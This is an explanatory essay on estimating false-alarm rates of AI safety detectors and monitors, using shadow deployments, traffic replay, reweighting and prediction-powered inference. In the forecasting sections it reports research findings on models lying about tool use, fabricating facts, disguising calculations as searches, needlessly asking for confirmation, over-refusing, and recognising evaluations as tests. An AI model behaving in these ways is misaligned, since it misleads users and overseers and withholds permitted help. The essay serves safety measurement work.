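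Suppose the detector flags 500 of a million messages, and reviewers find that 150 of 200 sampled flags were harmless. The flag rate is 0.05% and three quarters of the flags are wrong, so the FPR is about 0.0375%. This calculation divides by all messages instead of only the harmless ones, which makes little difference when harm is rare. If 1% of the traffic were harmful, the FPR would be 0.0379%.

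With 200 reviews, the 95% interval runs from about 0.033% to 0.042%. Reviewers would need to read about 700,000 randomly chosen messages for the same precision. However, reviewers who read only flagged messages learn nothing about the harmful messages that the detector missed.

### Shadow deployments in practice

A shadow period can expose systematic errors that a small test set misses. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes an AI agent monitor with a rule that treats repeated boilerplate as a sign of fabricated content. The monitor had raised no false alarms on four offline negatives, but this was weak evidence because the result is compatible with an FPR of up to 53%. On the monitor's first production run, the rule fired on a star-rating field that about ten legitimate sources shared, an error that would have recurred every day. The developers fixed it the same day, and the monitor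 then raised no alarms for 26 days.

The result also depends on which flags people review. *Owner-Harm* (2026) reports on Nous, a guard for AI agents that ran in shadow mode beside an existing rule-based system for 30,204 calls. Nous would have blocked four harmless calls that the rules correctly allowed, or 0.013% of all calls. That is a lower limit on its false alarms, because a harmless call that both systems blocked would count as agreement. The reviewer was also the system's developer and knew what Nous had decided, a weakness the paper acknowledges.

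Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, avoided both problems by giving clinicians a random sample and hiding the verdicts. They studied Ash, a mental-health chatbot, using 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share data for research. A language-model judge read each conversation four times and flagged it if at least three readings found signs of suicide risk or self-harm. Clinicians found such signs in 6 of 600 randomly chosen conversations. The judge had flagged those 6 and 5 others, so its FPR was 5 in 594, or 0.84%, with a 95% interval of 0.3% to 1.9%. (A negative here is a conversation without those signs.)

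In the same audit, the judge flagged 224 of 10,000 conversations from December 2025. A separate safety classifier had already flagged 156 of those, so clinicians read only the other 68 and found 33 false alarms. The judge's FPR on that batch was therefore between about 0.33%, if the 156 unread flags were all correct, and about 1.9%, if they were all wrong. Skipping flags that a second detector also raised saves time, but it can leave the FPR uncertain by a factor of almost six.

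Review capacity can also determine the threshold. In September, the team sent clinicians every conversation that the judge flagged at least once in four readings, unless the classifier had also caught it. Clinicians had to review 276 conversations, and 231 were false alarms. The team tightened the rule for December because clinicians couldn't keep up.

### Finding the harmless messages nobody thought of

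Flagged traffic can also show a benchmark designer which kinds of negative example are missing. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic uses to study conversations without having people read them. A model summarises each conversation, and the system groups similar summaries and describes each group. To look for false alarms, the researchers compared how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged conversations in each group with how concerning Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the group to be.

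The classifiers raised many flags in several groups that gave little cause for concern, including requests for help with résumés, programming questions about security or networking, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. A designer who starts from a list of harms would probably think of the security questions, but résumés are less obvious. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the classifiers reacted to the résumés' personal details, which also appear in attempts to track or target someone.

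This method finds candidates for a benchmark, but it doesn't measure an FPR. It treats Claude's concern score as the truth, so it misses mistakes that Claude and the classifiers share. Rare false alarms may not form a group.

### Forecasting from past conversations

Before release, a developer can replay old traffic. If a detector reads only users' messages, the developer just needs to run it on the stored messages. Measuring over-refusal or testing a detector that reads replies is harder, because the new model has to write new replies.

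The deployment simulation by Williams and colleagues is a useful template for such a check because they compared its forecasts with what happened. Graders counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in a candidate model's replies to real users' messages. After release, the researchers applied the same graders to the model's production traffic. This comparison tests criterion validity, which is whether the forecast agrees with a directly measured outcome.

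They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, they froze the final forecasts after the model's release but before anyone on the team had looked at the production outcomes. The table shows some of the results, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Rate for previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
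| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of 1.5-fold across the releases. The largest error was 21-fold, for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator but presents the action as a search.

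Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of production prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. Among kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the challenging prompts. Only four of the 13 cases come from the GPT-5.4 forecasts. The simulation's predictions were correct in all four, and those from the challenging prompts were correct in two. The other nine cases come from looking back at earlier releases.

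A simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model, had a slightly better average score across the 20 categories, though the simulation did better on 8 of the 11 that changed most. A developer who updates a detector should therefore check whether a forecast FPR predicts the updated detector's FPR better than the old detector's FPR does, because it may not if little has changed.

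The largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay system and the production system. Williams and colleagues measured those differences separately by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. A false-alarm forecast could also go wrong if the replay omits a system prompt, a tool or a filter that users encounter.

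Rates also varied while a single model was deployed, and this variation was typically larger than the typical change from one model to the next. Updates to system prompts may explain some of the variation within a deployment. An FPR measured on one week of traffic may therefore poorly predict the next month's rate, even if the detector stays the same.

### WildChat in place of private logs

Outside researchers can replay WildChat conversations instead of ChatGPT's traffic, which is private. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested how well this works by having five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations. They then compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates in production.

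The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the production rate, or a factor of about 11. With an error that large, a predicted FPR of 0.05% could mean a true rate anywhere from about 0.005% to 0.55%, or 50 to 5,500 false alarms per million harmless messages. Williams and colleagues report a much smaller average error, 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent production data.

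Predictions were far worse for six categories related to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. Their multiplicative errors were about 37 times as large as those for the other categories. This is expected because WildChat has few long tasks that involve tools. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

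Both studies forecast misbehaviour rather than false alarms, and neither tracked over-refusal as a category. The closest category is "confirmation hacking", in which a model needlessly asks for confirmation instead of doing the task, but this need not involve a refusal. Williams and colleagues ran a test called "agentic over-refusal", but only to study evaluation awareness. GPT-5.2 recognised all of the test's 318 transcripts as tests, and the paper gives no production rate for comparison.

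The method should extend to over-refusal, though. OpenAI states that the method could apply to any property of a deployed model, but that it can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. An over-refusal rate of 0.05% is a hundred times that frequency. The harder part would be deciding which refused requests were harmless. The closest evidence about false alarms comes from Anthropic's classifiers, which refused 1.4 to 2.8 times as often on WildChat as in production.

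### A synthetic audit that agreed with WildChat

Sheahan and Carroll also report a result that favours synthetic tests. They collected 15 models' replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, the automated auditing tool. Petri's scenarios are entirely synthetic and test for serious misconduct such as deception or resisting oversight. The two methods still ranked the 11 models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.973 and the same order for 53 of the 55 pairs.

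Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for why the methods agree, but don't know which is right. Ordinary conversations may pick up a broad safety tendency that also governs how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend largely on common failings, such as complying too readily, refusing at the wrong times or making things up. Both methods would then be measuring general quality, and their agreement would be weak evidence about rare, serious misconduct. The models' release dates could also account for some of the agreement, because scores from both methods followed a similar trend over time.

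Synthetic prompts can produce much the same ranking of models as real ones, but a developer can't work out from a ranking how many users a detector will interrupt.

### Reweighting by topic

If a developer can't test on real traffic, statistical corrections can bring a synthetic rate closer to the real one, but they all need an assumption that links the test to deployment. Kaur argues that without one, a benchmark result provides no information about deployment, and gives evidence that the assumption isn't trivial. Prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench resembled one another more than three times as strongly as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. Those prompts are harmful, but negative examples modelled closely on them may be just as unlike ordinary use.

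The simplest correction replaces the benchmark's mix of topics with the mix in real traffic. In this invented example, the benchmark has equal numbers of prompts on four topics:

| Topic | FPR on synthetic prompts | Share of benchmark | Share of real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security | 8% | 25% | 1% |
| Medicine | 3% | 25% | 3% |
| Fiction | 1% | 25% | 6% |
| Everything else | 0.1% | 25% | 90% |

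The benchmark's overall FPR is 3.0%. Weighting each topic's FPR by its share of real traffic gives 0.08% + 0.09% + 0.06% + 0.09%, or 0.32%. The correction needs only the topic shares, which a provider can publish without revealing any conversations. For instance, Tamkin and colleagues report that web and mobile app development accounts for over 10% of conversations on Claude.ai.

Reweighting by topic assumes that synthetic and real prompts on the same topic trigger the detector equally often. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, make the same distinction for language models that answer surveys in place of consumers. A synthetic panel may contain the wrong mix of people, or it may contain the right people giving the wrong answers. For a detector, the difference between the real and synthetic FPRs splits in the same way. If p and q are the shares of each topic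 in real and synthetic prompts, and r and s are the detector's FPRs on them,

real FPR − synthetic FPR = Σ (p − q) × r + Σ q × (r − s)

Changing the weights removes only the first sum. If real medical questions trigger the detector 1% of the time instead of 3%, the corrected figure in the example is still 0.06 percentage points too high. The developer would need some real medical questions to find that out.

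### Weights from a classifier

Topic is only one of many differences between synthetic and real prompts. Importance weighting can correct for several at once, using the kind of classifier that tells the two sources apart. If a developer trains it on equal numbers of each, and it gives a synthetic prompt a probability e of being synthetic, the prompt's weight is

w = (1 − e) ÷ e

A prompt to which the classifier assigns equal probabilities of being real and synthetic has e = 0.5 and a weight of 1. A prompt with a 99% predicted probability of being synthetic has a weight of about 0.01. The corrected FPR is the total weight of the flagged prompts divided by the total weight of all prompts.

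Researchers also use such weights outside safety testing. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) predicts how a language model will score on a new coding benchmark by reweighting its results on an old one. It gets the weights by modelling each set of prompts separately instead of training a classifier to tell the two sets apart.

Unequal weights make a test less precise. The effective sample size measures how much:

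ESS = (Σw)² ÷ Σw²

If all the weights are equal, the ESS is the number of prompts. Suppose a developer has 1,000 synthetic negatives, and the classifier gives 990 of them a 99% probability of being synthetic and the other 10 a 50% probability. Each group has a combined weight of 10. The ESS is 20² ÷ 10.1, or about 40, so the 1,000 prompts give roughly as much information as 40 would. A single false alarm among the 10 more plausible prompts would raise the corrected FPR by five percentage points.

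Tigre and Souto consider reweighting adequate when the ESS is more than 10% of the sample, risky between 1% and 10%, and useless below 1%. The example's ESS is 4% of the sample, which is in the risky range. These cut-offs come from survey panels and are only working defaults. Measuring an FPR below 0.1% requires thousands of effective negatives, so a developer doing this should check the ESS itself as well as its percentage of the sample.

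### Why weighting fails when sources hardly overlap

Weighting can only give more importance to prompts already in the synthetic set. If pasted server logs account for one percentage point of the real FPR and no synthetic prompt contains a server log, the reweighted FPR will still leave out that full point.

When the sources overlap only slightly, the estimate depends on a few unusual prompts. *Beyond IPS* (2026), which uses the same kind of classifier to evaluate online advertising systems, warns that weights can become extremely large when the classifier is confident. Here, that happens when the classifier is almost certain that a synthetic prompt is real. With e = 0.001, the prompt's weight is 999, as much as 999 prompts that the classifier rates equally likely to be real or synthetic.

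The ESS can look perfect even in the worst case, when none of the synthetic prompts resembles a real message. If the classifier is 99.9% sure that each of 1,000 prompts is synthetic, all the weights are about 0.001, and because they are equal, the ESS is 1,000, the maximum. Tigre and Souto therefore also check the classifier's AUC and recommend abandoning the correction if the AUC is above 0.95, whatever the ESS. Most of the simulated users that Mehri and colleagues tested would probably fail this check, since a classifier could distinguish them from real users with about 95% accuracy or better.

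A developer needs real messages to train the classifier, and with those messages they can usually run the detector directly and get a flag rate, which puts an upper bound on the FPR. Importance weighting is therefore most useful when the real messages are available only as summaries, such as their length, language and topic, or when the detector has to stay outside the company that holds the logs.

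### Prediction-powered inference

If a developer has plenty of real traffic but few human reviews, a language-model judge can stretch those reviews further. Treating the judge's verdicts as the truth would carry its mistakes into the FPR. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, instead use the human labels to measure the judge's bias and subtract it:

estimate = average of f over all N items − average of (f − Y) over the n reviewed items

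Here f is the judge's verdict and Y is the human one. Suppose a detector flags 10,000 messages in a month, and the judge labels 84% of them harmless. People review a random 200, of which the judge labelled 168 harmless (84%) and the people label 150 (75%). The judge overstates the harmless share by nine points in the sample, so the corrected share of all flagged messages is 84% − 9% = 75%. The FPR is this share times the flag rate, divided by the harmless share of all traffic, as in a shadow deployment.

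People reading those 200 messages would have reached 75% without the judge, so the gain is in precision. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √[variance of (f − Y) ÷ n + variance of f ÷ N]

If the judge and the human reviewers disagree on 22 of the 200 messages, the interval is about ±4.5 points, compared with ±6.0 for the human reviews alone. Reaching ±4.5 points without the judge would take about 360 human reviews.

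A poor judge can make the original method less precise than human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by adapting to the quality of the predictions. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, extend the approach to the FPR, the true-positive rate and the AUC. Their estimate has the form

human-only estimate + ω × (judge-based estimate on all items − judge-based estimate on reviewed items)

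where ω controls how much the judge counts. With a suitable ω, the variance in large samples is never higher than with human labels alone.

The "large samples" condition is important when false alarms are rare. If the FPR is 0.0375%, a random sample of 600 messages will usually contain no false positives, so reviewers can't measure the judge's bias on them. Reviewers should sample the flagged messages heavily, as in the example, and read a separate sample of unflagged ones if they want to know what the detector misses.

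The basic method also requires the reviewed items to come from the same source as the rest. If a developer used a benchmark's labelled synthetic prompts as the reviewed items and real traffic as the unlabelled ones, the method would measure the judge's bias on synthetic prompts and subtract it from the figure for real traffic. Zou and colleagues provide versions for cases where the two sources differ, but the sources must still overlap.

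An accurate overall figure can also hide errors for particular groups. Tigre and Souto cite a study of survey answers in which a correction for the whole population increased the bias for women by 58.5%. A detector's corrected false positive rate could likewise be right on average but understate how often the detector wrongly flags nurses or security researchers.

### Privacy and access

The developer of a chatbot can make all these checks, but few others can, because providers seldom share usage data. Tamkin and colleagues give several reasons for this. Sharing the logs could compromise users' privacy or help competitors, reading them can distress reviewers, and millions of messages a day are far too many for people to read.

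Even a provider sees only part of its traffic. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic and any conversation with an attached file. An FPR measured on the remaining traffic would not include any false alarms that long attachments cause.

People who share their conversations may also differ from those who don't. Reweighting can help if the two groups differ in topic or language, but not if people withhold exactly the harmless messages that a detector would flag, such as embarrassing medical questions. In Tigre and Souto's simulations, when the chance of getting an answer depended on the answer itself, the 95% intervals contained the true value at most 0.2% of the time.

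Public data avoids the problem of access but becomes outdated. WildChat's conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, found large changes even within that period. They compared sets of English prompts using MAUVE, which measures how similar collections of text are, with higher scores meaning more similar. Randomly chosen sets scored 0.96 on average, sets from different periods 0.54, and sets from different regions only 0.05. In a small sample they read themselves, later prompts tended to be longer and give more detailed instructions. A detector's FPR on WildChat is therefore an average over several user populations, which may all differ from a current product's users.

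WildChat also differs from other services in what people ask for. Tamkin and colleagues found many requests for image-generation prompts in it, while LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, had more conversations in which users tested a model's abilities and limits. Coding was common in both datasets and on Claude.ai.

Logs of agents at work are even scarcer. To simulate coding agents, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 sessions from OpenAI's own employees, along with the code as it stood at the time and a database of past tool results. When another model imitated the tools using this material, a judge mistook simulated sessions for real ones 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without it. Outsiders have nothing similar, so they can't easily check how often a detector wrongly stops an agent that is reading a log file or sending a legitimate email.

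Providers can publish useful evidence without releasing conversations. Stamatis and colleagues withheld their transcripts because they contain sensitive disclosures, but reported enough counts for readers to calculate the judge's FPR and its interval. A provider could do the same for a detector by publishing the flag rate, the number of flags reviewed, the share of those found harmless, the dates covered and the kinds of traffic left out. It could also run an outside benchmark's detectors on private traffic and return only the totals.

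Clio shows how to describe false alarms without exposing users' private information. It tells the summarising model to omit private details, drops groups with too few users or conversations, and has another model remove any description that still identifies someone. Tamkin and colleagues also used an invented character to illustrate the Dungeons & Dragons problem. However, dropping small groups hides false alarms that affect only a few people, so a published list will tend to leave out those affecting people in rare professions or speakers of small languages.

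Sheahan and Carroll ask AI companies to check open datasets, collected with users' consent, against their private traffic. A company could run several detectors on both and publish the ratio of each detector's two false-alarm rates. If the ratios were similar across detectors, outsiders could use them to correct their own results until the traffic changed.
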